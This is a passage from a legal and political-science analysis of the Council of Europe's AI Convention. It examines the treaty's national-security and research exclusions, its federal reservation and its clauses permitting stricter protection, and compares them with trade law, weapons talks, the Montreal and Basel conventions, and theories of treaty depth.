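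The AI Act is stricter about the supplier's side of the same purchase. A supplier that markets a system for both policing and national security has to meet the Act's requirements for the whole product, because its purpose is not exclusively national security. The Act still does not cover the intelligence service's own use. If the service orders a separate version for itself, the Act does not apply to that version at all, even if the software is almost identical. Governments therefore have some incentive to buy separately, although it costs more.

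Human rights treaties still apply to the intelligence service. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the UK's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards. But courts usually examine surveillance after it has started, and people under secret surveillance seldom know enough to complain. They would have especially benefited from the Convention's duties to assess and document a system in advance.

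### A model that never leaves its developer

A company might train a very capable model and keep it for its own staff, who use it to write software and design the next model. Whether this counts as research on a system "not yet made available for use" depends on whether employees count as users. The Explanatory Report's list of stages in a system's life pairs "making the systems available for use" with "supply", which suggests handing the system to someone else. But deployment and operation come later in the same list, and a model that a whole company relies on has clearly reached those stages.

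The purpose of the work is a clearer test. If the company uses the model to screen job applicants or monitor employees, the exclusion does not apply because this is not research. If it uses the model to run experiments, the exclusion applies unless the experiments could interfere with people's rights, for example because the model can access external computer networks. Even then, a Party that has declared "other appropriate measures" for companies would have considerable freedom in how to respond.

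Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes a company supplying it for its own use in the EU, so internal hiring software is covered. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly apply when a company places a model on the market. Its recitals exempt a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to do research inside a laboratory could meet these conditions for years.

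For such a model, the prospect of later compliance gives weak protection. The Explanatory Report's expectation about design and development matters only if the company eventually makes the model available, and some harms, such as theft of the model, could happen before then. The most relevant remaining duty is to exchange information under Article 25, but it applies only "as appropriate", and a government cannot share information that the company has not given it.

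### The federal clause and the ban on other reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a provision's effect on that state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may generally make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Article 34 of the AI Convention permits only one reservation, which is for federal states.

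The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a treaty binds a state throughout its territory, and a state cannot use its constitution to excuse non-performance. A federal government would therefore be responsible for its regions without Article 33 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. That article lets a federal state accept the Framework Convention's obligations only as far as its division of powers allows, provided that the Framework Convention applies to the central government. Where regions have jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must send them the provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

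If the United States joined with this reservation, a federal agency that used software to decide pension claims would have to comply in full. For software used in a state's prisons, the federal government might only have to encourage the state to comply. How much the clause excludes depends on the country's constitution. The US Congress can regulate companies that trade across state lines, so much private AI would remain under federal authority, but Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws.

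The Explanatory Report justifies the reservation as a way of "enabling the largest possible number of States" to join, and cites the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention as a precedent. The cybercrime clause is stricter, because a federal state may not use it to exclude or substantially diminish its main duties on criminal law. The AI Convention sets no such minimum for the regions. Federal countries that have signed include Bosnia and Herzegovina and Canada, both listed in the Dutch Treaty Database, as well as Switzerland and the United States. A state that did not make the reservation when it signed may do so when it ratifies, but not later.

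The ban on other reservations looks demanding, but the exclusions in Article 3 already do much of the work that reservations would have done. A government worried about its intelligence service does not need a reservation on national security, because the text gives one to everybody. The text also makes the exclusion harder to see and to contest:

| | Reservation | Exclusion in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|---|
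| Who benefits | The state that makes it | Every Party |
| When a state must claim it | On signing or ratifying | Whenever it wishes |
| Notice to other governments | The Council of Europe notifies them | None |
| Review | The Conference of the Parties discusses its effects | No specific review |

Under Article 24, parties report on how they apply the Convention to public authorities and companies but have no express duty to list what they have left out, which makes the exclusions even harder to see. Reservations would also have limited the loss of coverage to the states that insisted on them, and exempting one reluctant state sometimes allows the others to agree on more.

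The ban on reservations still has some effect. A state that objects to the duty to document AI systems in its welfare offices cannot use a reservation to remove it. The state has to comply, use whatever flexibility the article offers, or stay out of the treaty.

### Whether a state can decide alone that its security is at stake

Trade law provides the best evidence on this question because governments have litigated it. Besides the general exceptions for aims such as health and privacy, Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, arms or other military supplies, or be taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". The WTO agreement on services, which would cover many AI products, has a similar exception.

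In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine brought a WTO case, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security claim. The United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that the claim was not open to review. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed and divided the decision between itself and the government:

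- The panel decides whether an emergency exists. It must involve armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
- The government defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely it has to explain them.
- The government also decides what is necessary, as long as its measure could plausibly protect those interests.

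Russia won. Its conflict with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency, and the panel found the restrictions plausibly connected to it.

Later panels used the same approach and sometimes rejected the claim. In 2020 a panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security claim for measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers during a diplomatic rupture. It rejected the claim for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that pirated the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had no plausible link to security. In December 2022 panels rejected American security claims for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and for a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". They found that neither global overproduction of the metals nor the tensions over Hong Kong amounted to an emergency in international relations.

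The United States rejected these rulings, arguing as it had for decades that WTO panels cannot review national security decisions. It appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, so the reports never took legal effect. The panels have established a workable test, but it is not yet clear that a powerful government will obey it.

The wording of newer agreements also favours the government. The security exceptions in the USMCA and the CPTPP keep the phrase "it considers necessary" but drop the GATT's list of circumstances. If a government banned a foreign company's AI model as an espionage risk, a WTO panel could examine whether there was an emergency, while a USMCA panel would have little to examine beyond good faith. The United States went further in its trade agreement with Peru, in which a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies once a government invokes it.

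Article 3(2) of the AI Convention does not contain the words "it considers". As worded, whether an activity relates to national security is a question of fact that another Party can dispute, so governments have less discretion than under the trade clauses. But the Convention has no compulsory way to settle disputes, so in practice each Party will decide alone.

### Autonomous weapons and the law that already applies

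Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under a different treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human operator doing either. An expert group worked on the elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to September 2026.

The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), contained two provisions that preserve existing law. One affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, "applies fully to the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons. The other was a version of the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. The clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. This would prevent a government from arguing that a new agreement permits whatever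 the agreement does not mention.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus. A week later, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the report affirmed that humanitarian law applies and required human judgment and control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report. The final version narrowed the reference from all international law to humanitarian law, and removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability. The chair used the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law, so the narrowing may be less complete than Human Rights Watch suggests.

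Some governments used the preservation of existing law as an argument against adding to it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applied and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Türkiye stated a similar position before the report was adopted, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. It understood the elements as creating no new obligations, and read each "must" as applying to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go. This matters for Türkiye because it has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons.

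In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed additions so that the draft would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. The additions would have banned autonomous weapons that target people and limited the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, by contrast, can become a lawful target and then stop being one before the weapon strikes.

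On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend up to two years developing rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

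Even a strong agreement in Geneva might not cover every use of weapons that falls outside the AI Convention. The ICRC warned that weapons built to target people could spread to law enforcement. The AI Convention would apply if police used one. But if soldiers used one against rioters in peacetime, their government could call it a defence matter and so outside the Convention. That would leave only general human rights law, because humanitarian law would not apply without an armed conflict.

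### Whether the exclusions were the price of a treaty

Supporters can argue that the Convention would not exist without these exclusions. The argument is strongest for national security, at least for the EU, which could not have joined alone if the treaty had regulated a subject reserved to its member states. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, all with large intelligence services, have also signed. But none of the three has ratified, so the exclusions have not yet secured the participation that would justify them.

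The Council of Europe has been more flexible about defence elsewhere than its founding statute suggests. Its modernised data protection convention of 2018 covers data processing for national security and defence. Governments can make exceptions to certain duties by law, where necessary and proportionate, but independent review is still required. The AI Convention's drafters could have copied that approach, at least for administrative uses such as recruitment. Doing so might have delayed the treaty or reduced the number of signatures, since the 2018 convention still lacked the ratifications it needed six years later. However, security was only one of the subjects governments had to consider in that case.

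Critics reply that the exclusions leave some of the riskiest uses of AI uncovered. The objection is strongest for secret surveillance, where losing advance assessment and record-keeping matters most. It is weaker for weapons, because a duty to take "appropriate measures" would have added little to the law on choosing targets. For research, its strength depends on how long developers keep powerful models in-house.

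None of the exclusions directly reduces a Party's obligations in its hospitals, schools or welfare offices, but governments could weaken those obligations by classifying ordinary administration as national security. The Conference of the Parties could make that harder by inviting each government to name the public bodies to which it does not apply the Convention, which would reveal no operational secrets.

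## Clauses that allow stricter protection

The exclusions in Article 3 let a government do less than the rest of the Convention requires, while Articles 21 and 22 preserve its freedom to do more. These two articles are also deferential, but they make the Convention give way mostly to law that protects people better.

### Articles 21 and 22 and the clause they follow

Under Article 21, nothing in the Convention may be read as "limiting, derogating from or otherwise affecting" the human rights and related legal rights that a Party's own law or its other treaties guarantee. Article 22 preserves each Party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the Convention provides.

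Suppose a country's law entitles every welfare claimant to a hearing before a human official. The Convention requires effective procedural guarantees but does not mention a hearing. Article 21 prevents a ministry that wants to save money from arguing that the newer treaty now defines what it owes claimants. Article 22 would leave a parliament free to introduce such a hearing for the first time.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report extends Article 22 to "existing and future binding international instruments", but the savings clause in Article 27(1) covers only agreements that the Parties have already concluded. Two Parties that later agree on stricter audits can therefore rely on Article 22, while Parties that agree on looser ones have to meet the Vienna Convention's conditions for side agreements.

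Article 21 of the AI Convention is modelled on Article 53 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Nothing in the European Convention "shall be construed as limiting or derogating from" rights that a state ensures under its own laws or its other agreements. Article 21 adds the words "otherwise affecting" and "other related legal rights and obligations". These additions could help companies as well as individuals, since the European Convention also protects a company's property. A developer might claim that a strict reading of the duty to document AI systems affects its property rights. The claim would seldom succeed, because states may generally restrict the use of property in the public interest.

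Whether protection is "wider" can be unclear when a law strengthens one right but weakens another. Irish courts once banned two counselling agencies from giving pregnant women information about abortion clinics abroad. When the agencies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, Ireland relied on the clause that is now Article 53, arguing that freedom of expression should not reduce the protection Irish law gave to the unborn. In *Open Door* (1992), the court still found that the ban breached freedom of expression. AI laws can involve similar trade-offs. A law that made messaging services scan private messages for images of child abuse would protect children more but privacy less, and Article 22 offers no way to decide whether that is wider protection.

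### Stricter measures in environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2(11), Parties "may take more stringent measures than those required by this Article" (UN Environment Programme, *Article 2*). The clause has no conditions. It was also hardly necessary, because the Protocol sets upper limits on each chemical and a country that uses less already complies.

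The Basel Convention of 1989, on trade in hazardous waste, sets two conditions on stricter protection. Article 4(11), in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), lets a Party impose additional requirements to better protect health and the environment if they are consistent with the Basel Convention and "in accordance with the rules of international law". An exporting country could use the second condition to challenge a strict waste law under trade rules. Article 22 of the AI Convention contains neither condition, but a Party still has its trade duties, because the article governs only how the AI Convention is interpreted.

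Under the Basel Convention, one country's stricter rule can also create duties for other Parties. When a Party bans waste imports and notifies the others, Article 4(1) requires them to stop exports to it. The treaty also covers shipments of waste that only the importing country's law classifies as hazardous. The AI Convention has no similar provisions. If Uruguay were a Party and banned software that infers emotions from faces, Japan would not have to stop Japanese companies from selling it there, and Uruguay would have to enforce the ban alone.

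### A minimum in the Convention and a maximum in EU law

A minimum-standard clause stops a treaty from weakening stricter laws, but it does not strengthen weaker ones. Suppose a treaty requires agencies to keep records of automated decisions for one year. The clause lets a country that already requires five years keep its rule. A country with no rule has to introduce one because of the treaty's record-keeping duty, not because of the clause.

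The clause also does not stop the stricter country from cutting its five years to one. Preventing that would require a non-regression clause, which the Convention does not have for AI. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has one that forbids either side from weakening its labour or environmental protection in ways that affect trade or investment.

A law can also set a maximum. The Council of the EU, in its April 2026 decision to join the Convention, described the AI Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation". Under full harmonisation, member states' rules may be neither stricter nor weaker than the common standard. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The purpose is a single market, in which a company that complies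 with one set of rules can sell in 27 countries.

Article 22 does not help a member state that wants a stricter law, because it is EU law that prevents the state from adopting one. Even if the state were a Party, the article would establish only that the Convention did not prevent it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 53 is much like Article 53 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Melloni* (2013), Italy had convicted a man in his absence, and Spain's constitution would have allowed his surrender only on condition of a retrial. The court held that Spain could not add this condition, because EU legislation had already harmonised the rules on such cases.

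An exception in Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI, and allow collective agreements that do the same. Germany could, for example, require an employer to get its works council's consent before using AI to score staff. It is less clear whether the exception covers job applicants, who do not yet work for the employer. Article 5(5) also lets member states pass more restrictive laws on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

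The EU's founding treaties also let a member state pass a new law that is stricter than market legislation like the AI Act, but only under narrow conditions. The state needs the Commission's approval, new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state.

### A ban on live face recognition

A country might ban both police and shops from using live face recognition in public places, and ban the sale of systems built for it. The June 2022 draft of the Convention would have banned much of the police use, but the final text leaves open whether to ban it.

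| | Police use | Use by shops | Sale of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | May ban | May ban | May ban |
| EU law, for a member state | May ban | Probably may ban | Probably may not ban |
| Trade law | Seldom relevant | May ban if it can justify the restriction | May ban if it can justify the restriction |

Article 16(4) of the Convention leaves each Party to decide whether to ban an AI system. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report recommends that a government consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, examine whether other measures could reduce that risk, and set up a review that could reverse the ban later. These steps are not binding, so a government could skip them and still ban the system without breaching the Convention.

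The EU's AI Act forbids police to use live remote identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even these exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law to permit them, so a state that passes no such law has a complete ban on police use.

Article 5(5) is a less certain basis for rules on shops, since the rest of that paragraph deals with law enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation is a stronger basis because it lets member states add their own limits on processing biometric data. Neither authorises a ban on sales. A supplier whose system met the AI Act's requirements could argue that such a ban blocked a lawful product from the single market. Norway would face the same limits once the AI Act applied there through the European Economic Area.

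Trade law does little to limit a ban on police use of face recognition, because a government that decides not to use a product does not normally break a trade commitment. The rest of the ban is more open to challenge. In a 2005 case about American laws against online gambling, the United States had promised to admit the service, and the WTO's Appellate Body treated a total ban on it as a quota of zero. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but lost because American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A country that banned face recognition would have to rely on the exceptions for privacy or public morals, and its case would be much weaker if it exempted a domestic supplier.

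Article 22 is no defence to a trade claim. Following the steps that the Explanatory Report recommends would help a government more, because a trade panel also considers whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. A government that had tested the alternatives and recorded why they failed could use that record as evidence.

### How the ozone treaty's minimum rose

The Montreal Protocol is the best test of whether governments use their freedom to do more than a treaty requires, and whether the treaty's minimum then rises. It began with modest limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which firefighters used. The Parties tightened the limits on both in London and again in Copenhagen. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the London decisions,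 and UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) records the Copenhagen ones. The table gives the limits on consumption in industrialised countries as a share of 1986 levels, excluding exemptions for essential uses.

| Decision | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 100% from early 1992 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
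| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

Some governments were ahead of the treaty at each stage. At the London meeting, thirteen governments, including Australia, Canada and West Germany, promised in UNEP's *Declaration on chlorofluorocarbons* (1990) to end CFCs by 1997, three years before the new deadline. A year later, seven European governments made a similar promise and called for a tighter timetable. Their text, UNEP's *Statement on control measures* (1991), refers to a London resolution that had urged stricter measures in "the spirit of the paragraph 11 of Article 2". This is the most direct evidence that the clause had some influence, at least as a text to cite.

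The United States was next to act, with the White House announcing in February 1992 that American production would end by the close of 1995, whatever other countries did (Fitzwater, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances*, 1992). American CFC production was already 42 percent below its 1986 level, a larger cut than the treaty required. In November the Parties adopted the same deadline, "mirroring the domestic commitment", according to a press release from the EPA, the American environmental regulator (*Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1992). The European Community then ended its CFC production a year before the treaty deadline.

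The sequence is consistent with the idea that leaders raise the minimum standard, but new scientific evidence also favored stricter rules. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that data released after the signing confirmed a previously uncertain link between the chemicals and ozone loss. The White House also cited new findings. Governments that had already committed themselves also had reason to want a stricter treaty because it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

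The Protocol's voting rule mattered at least as much as Article 2(11). If the Parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical. Under the original text, that majority had to represent at least half of total consumption. Since August 1992, when an amendment agreed in London took effect, it has instead had to include majorities of both the developing countries and the other Parties. The new limits normally take effect six months after formal notice and bind every Party, including those that voted against them. Richer countries also helped by paying into a fund for developing countries, which had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. UNEP reports that annual production of the controlled chemicals fell from over 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 by the end of 2010.

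The minimum did not always rise to the level the strictest governments wanted. At Copenhagen the Parties also set limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging substitutes for CFCs. Miro and Cox, writing for heating and cooling engineers in *Montreal Protocol revised in Copenhagen*, report that some governments had wanted to end HCFCs as early as 2005, but the treaty allowed them until 2030. They called this a major victory for American negotiators and the industry. The United States, which had led on CFCs, thus preferred a slower schedule for the chemicals replacing them. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the European Community failed to get controls on HCFC production in 1997, and the Parties did not speed up the schedule for developing countries until 2007.

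The minimum rose much more slowly under the Basel Convention. In 1995 its Parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which forbids industrialised countries from exporting hazardous waste to developing ones. The EU put the ban into law in 1997, but the amendment took effect only in December 2019. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that the amendment binds only the Parties that have consented to it.

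The AI Convention is closer to the Basel Convention in this respect. It is more rigid in one way, because an amendment binds no Party until every Party has accepted it. According to the Explanatory Report, Parties are expected to use amendments mainly for minor technical changes and separate protocols for major ones. The AI Convention also has no figure comparable to "50 percent of 1986 levels" that a majority could tighten.

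Full harmonisation also prevents member states from pushing EU standards up by first passing stricter laws of their own. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (1998) noted that several member states had passed stricter laws on HCFCs and on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and that this was putting "considerable pressure" on the Community to revise its own rules. They could pass these laws because the EU's founding treaties let member states exceed its environmental legislation. For most uses of AI, a member state can argue for a stricter EU rule but cannot first adopt one at home to show that it works.

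### Whether a minimum becomes a target

Even where stricter laws are allowed, lawmakers may treat a published minimum as the level to aim for. Methyl bromide is a fairly clear example. The Montreal Protocol's deadline for industrialised countries to end production was 2005, but American law set a deadline of 2001. In August 1998, the European Commission cited the American date as a reason for the Community to match it. That October, Congress changed the Clean Air Act to require a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2000 also ended production at the close of 2004, rather than in 2001 as the Commission had proposed.

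The Protocol allowed both to act sooner. The treaty was not the only cause, since American farmers had objected to losing a pesticide that their foreign competitors could still use, but it gave Congress a defensible date to fall back on. However, the Parties had made the treaty's own date stricter only the year before, when they changed it from 2010 to an earlier year.

Governments have sometimes made it a general policy not to exceed minimum requirements. The British government that took office in 2010 told its departments not to go beyond the minimum requirements of EU directives except in unusual circumstances. Critics of regulation call going beyond them gold-plating. The instruction alone does not show how many stricter laws it prevented.

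The record on CFCs points the other way. EU law still covers seven ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol does not, according to the European Environment Agency's *Ozone depleting substances 2025* (2025). A minimum seems most likely to become a target when going further is expensive and competitors abroad need not follow, which is how many governments see AI regulation.

Switzerland is the closest thing to a test of this objection for AI. As the objection predicts, its government chose to make the smaller changes that the Convention requires rather than move closer to the AI Act. But a government working group had earlier seen no need for new law, so the Convention's minimum requirements probably led to more legislation than there would otherwise have been.

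## Does deference lower obligations? Theory and evidence

American law on methyl bromide and Swiss law on AI give conflicting evidence on whether a treaty's minimum lowers or raises what governments do. Political scientists have looked for a more general pattern since at least 1980. Some expect the least willing government to set the level of any agreement. If so, a deferential clause may only reflect a weakness the agreement would have had anyway. Others expect governments to promise more if the reluctant ones are allowed to do less.

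### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal generalized the pessimistic view in a 1980 book on fisheries, calling it the "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), set out its three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, governments judge proposals by their expected consequences, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. If these hold, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". A government that wants strict audits of AI systems would then get only the audits that the most reluctant negotiator will accept.

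Underdal recognised that arguments, payments or political pressure could sometimes move a reluctant state. In 1998 Underdal also limited the veto to pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without. The United States, for example, rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but could not stop it from entering into force.

By that test, hardly any state was pivotal to the Convention, which needs only five ratifications. But if second-hand accounts of the talks are right, European governments made concessions on private companies because they wanted an American signature. Whether a state is pivotal therefore depends on what the others are trying to achieve. European states could have made a treaty among themselves without the United States, but they needed it to join if the treaty was to include the country where most leading AI developers are based.

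Hovi and Sprinz accept the logic but think it applies less widely than people assume, partly because some bodies vote. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the decision rules in treaty texts, but 79 percent of those that governments used in practice. Underdal's first assumption therefore fits governments' practice more closely than their treaty texts. The Montreal Protocol's text is one exception, since it lets Parties tighten limits by majority vote.

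A second reason is that once a treaty exists, failed talks usually leave it in place, whereas Underdal's law assumes that each state then goes its own way. The state that likes the treaty most can therefore veto changes to it. In 1990, for example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions on Iraq, but once the Council had adopted them, any permanent member could block their removal. The United Kingdom's proposals in 1996–97 to limit the powers of the EU's Court of Justice failed because treaty changes needed unanimity.

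The rule that every Party must accept an amendment to the AI Convention makes stricter duties hard to add, but it would also let one Party preserve the duty to document AI systems if all the others wanted to drop it. The rule protects only the text. Where an article takes its content from domestic law, a government can change that content through its own parliament, without the other Parties' consent. Underdal's law does not cover this risk, because it arises after the negotiations end. The risk is smaller where international law sets a minimum alongside domestic law, as in Article 4.

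A state's reluctance can also weaken during a negotiation. In the 1980s, a European directive on pollution from large power plants required unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious member state. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was isolated, and it then made concessions. Negotiators who offer a deferential clause early may never learn whether the reluctant state would have given way.

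### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states mostly obey their treaties even with little threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague texts, weak administrations and unexpected events. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments choose their treaties and may choose ones they can easily obey.

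They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed the local orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that kept its rehearsals, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Compliance figures can mislead in the same way unless someone also measures how difficult the treaty is to comply with.

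Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Since nobody can observe that, they suggest estimating it from the status quo when states signed or from the trend before then. The choice can matter a good deal. If a government had already drafted an AI bill when it signed the Convention, comparing its later law with its law at signing would attribute to the Convention a change that was coming anyway.

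Their model of trade explains why deep treaties should need enforcement. In it, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent can survive if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the numbers they chose, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

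The historical evidence is broadly consistent with this. SALT II let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. When world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, retaliation against violators also became more nearly automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and governments broke it repeatedly. For example, it limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000.

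The same article calls the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most cuts in chlorofluorocarbons came before states ratified it. That description is fair for the 1987 text but less convincing for the limits that the Parties later tightened, although some governments had already promised the same cuts.

The Convention has no compulsory way to settle disputes, so this theory predicts shallow duties and good compliance. National reports that describe full compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty had changed anything. But the tariff model only partly fits human rights duties. Japan gains little when Norway documents the software in its welfare offices, and Norway gains little by secretly failing to do so. Governments are therefore less tempted to cheat than in trade, and less interested in punishing others who do. The model fits better where governments fear that strict rules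 will drive AI companies to a neighbour.

### Whether more members mean weaker duties

If the least willing member sets the level of obligation, a treaty can be deep or have many members, but not both. In the simplest version of this argument, eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, vote on one policy for all. If all eleven join, they adopt the sixth state's preferred policy. If only the five most cooperative join, they adopt the third state's preferred policy, which involves deeper cooperation.

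*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different emission targets for different countries.

Gilligan's model lets states bargain over a separate level for each state. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the terms. The example compares a treaty among all five with one that excludes the heaviest polluter.

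| Pollution after the treaty | All five join | Heaviest polluter stays out |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the terms | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three similar states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| World total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The heaviest polluter gets an easier target of cutting its emissions by about a third, though this is still a large cut in absolute terms. In return, the three similar states cut their pollution much further. Bringing in the reluctant state on softer terms therefore leads most of the others to do more.

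An important weakness of the example, which Gilligan acknowledges, is that the heaviest polluter would be slightly better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from everyone else's cuts without making its own. The model prevents this by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. Real treaties seldom work that way, and the Convention can enter into force before most of its signatories have joined.

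The Convention lets states protect people to different degrees, because measures can vary with risk and each state can choose how to cover private companies. But in Gilligan's model, a softer target is a specific promise that the other members bargained for and will enforce. Ukraine declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", which doesn't commit it to any particular level of protection. A schedule listing what each Party had agreed to require of companies would be much closer to the model and would show the other Parties what they were getting in return.

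Such a schedule would take time to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful because compliance is more burdensome for some states than others, while tailoring agreements multiplies the negotiations needed. Domestic-law wording adapts a duty to each country without separate talks, but only by letting each country do the tailoring itself.

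Whether an agreement is a group's first may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists when a group of states makes its first trade agreement, because the members of a large group want more varied things. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties resemble trade treaties in this respect, cautious duties in a first convention are unsurprising, and a later protocol would be a better test of how deeply the Parties are willing to commit.

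A shallow agreement can sometimes be the better choice. In the economic model of climate policy in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, loose agreements with many members produce more welfare than tight agreements with few. That result applies to a shared good such as a stable climate, where every additional member's effort helps everyone. But a hearing for a rejected welfare claimant mostly benefits that claimant, so wide membership does less to make up for a weak duty.

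### Flexibility as insurance

The most direct defence of deferential clauses treats them as insurance. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* explains that a government may refuse a demanding treaty because it cannot foresee how burdensome the treaty will be. If the government can later leave, suspend a duty or adjust it, joining is less risky, and negotiators can write deeper commitments.

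Barbara Koremenos and two co-authors, whose work Helfer summarises, predicted in 2001 that treaties would be more flexible when the future is uncertain, when states disagree strongly about who should gain, and when many states take part. AI meets at least the first condition about as well as any subject. On this account, flexible wording in an AI treaty may be a reasonable response to a fast-changing technology rather than a sign that governments were unwilling to act.

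However, if a treaty is too easy to escape, governments will use the escape whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners, expecting this, will put less effort into complying themselves. If it is too hard to escape, some states will not join, and others may break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. Drafters have to find a condition for escape that only governments in real difficulty can meet.

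The usual tools of this kind have visible drawbacks for the governments that use them. A study that Helfer cites found exit clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties, and the most common ones require six or twelve months' notice. A government that leaves has to announce it, and its partners can respond. The Convention's references to domestic law last indefinitely, and a government can use them without announcing it or giving anything up, which makes them the kind of tool most open to abuse.

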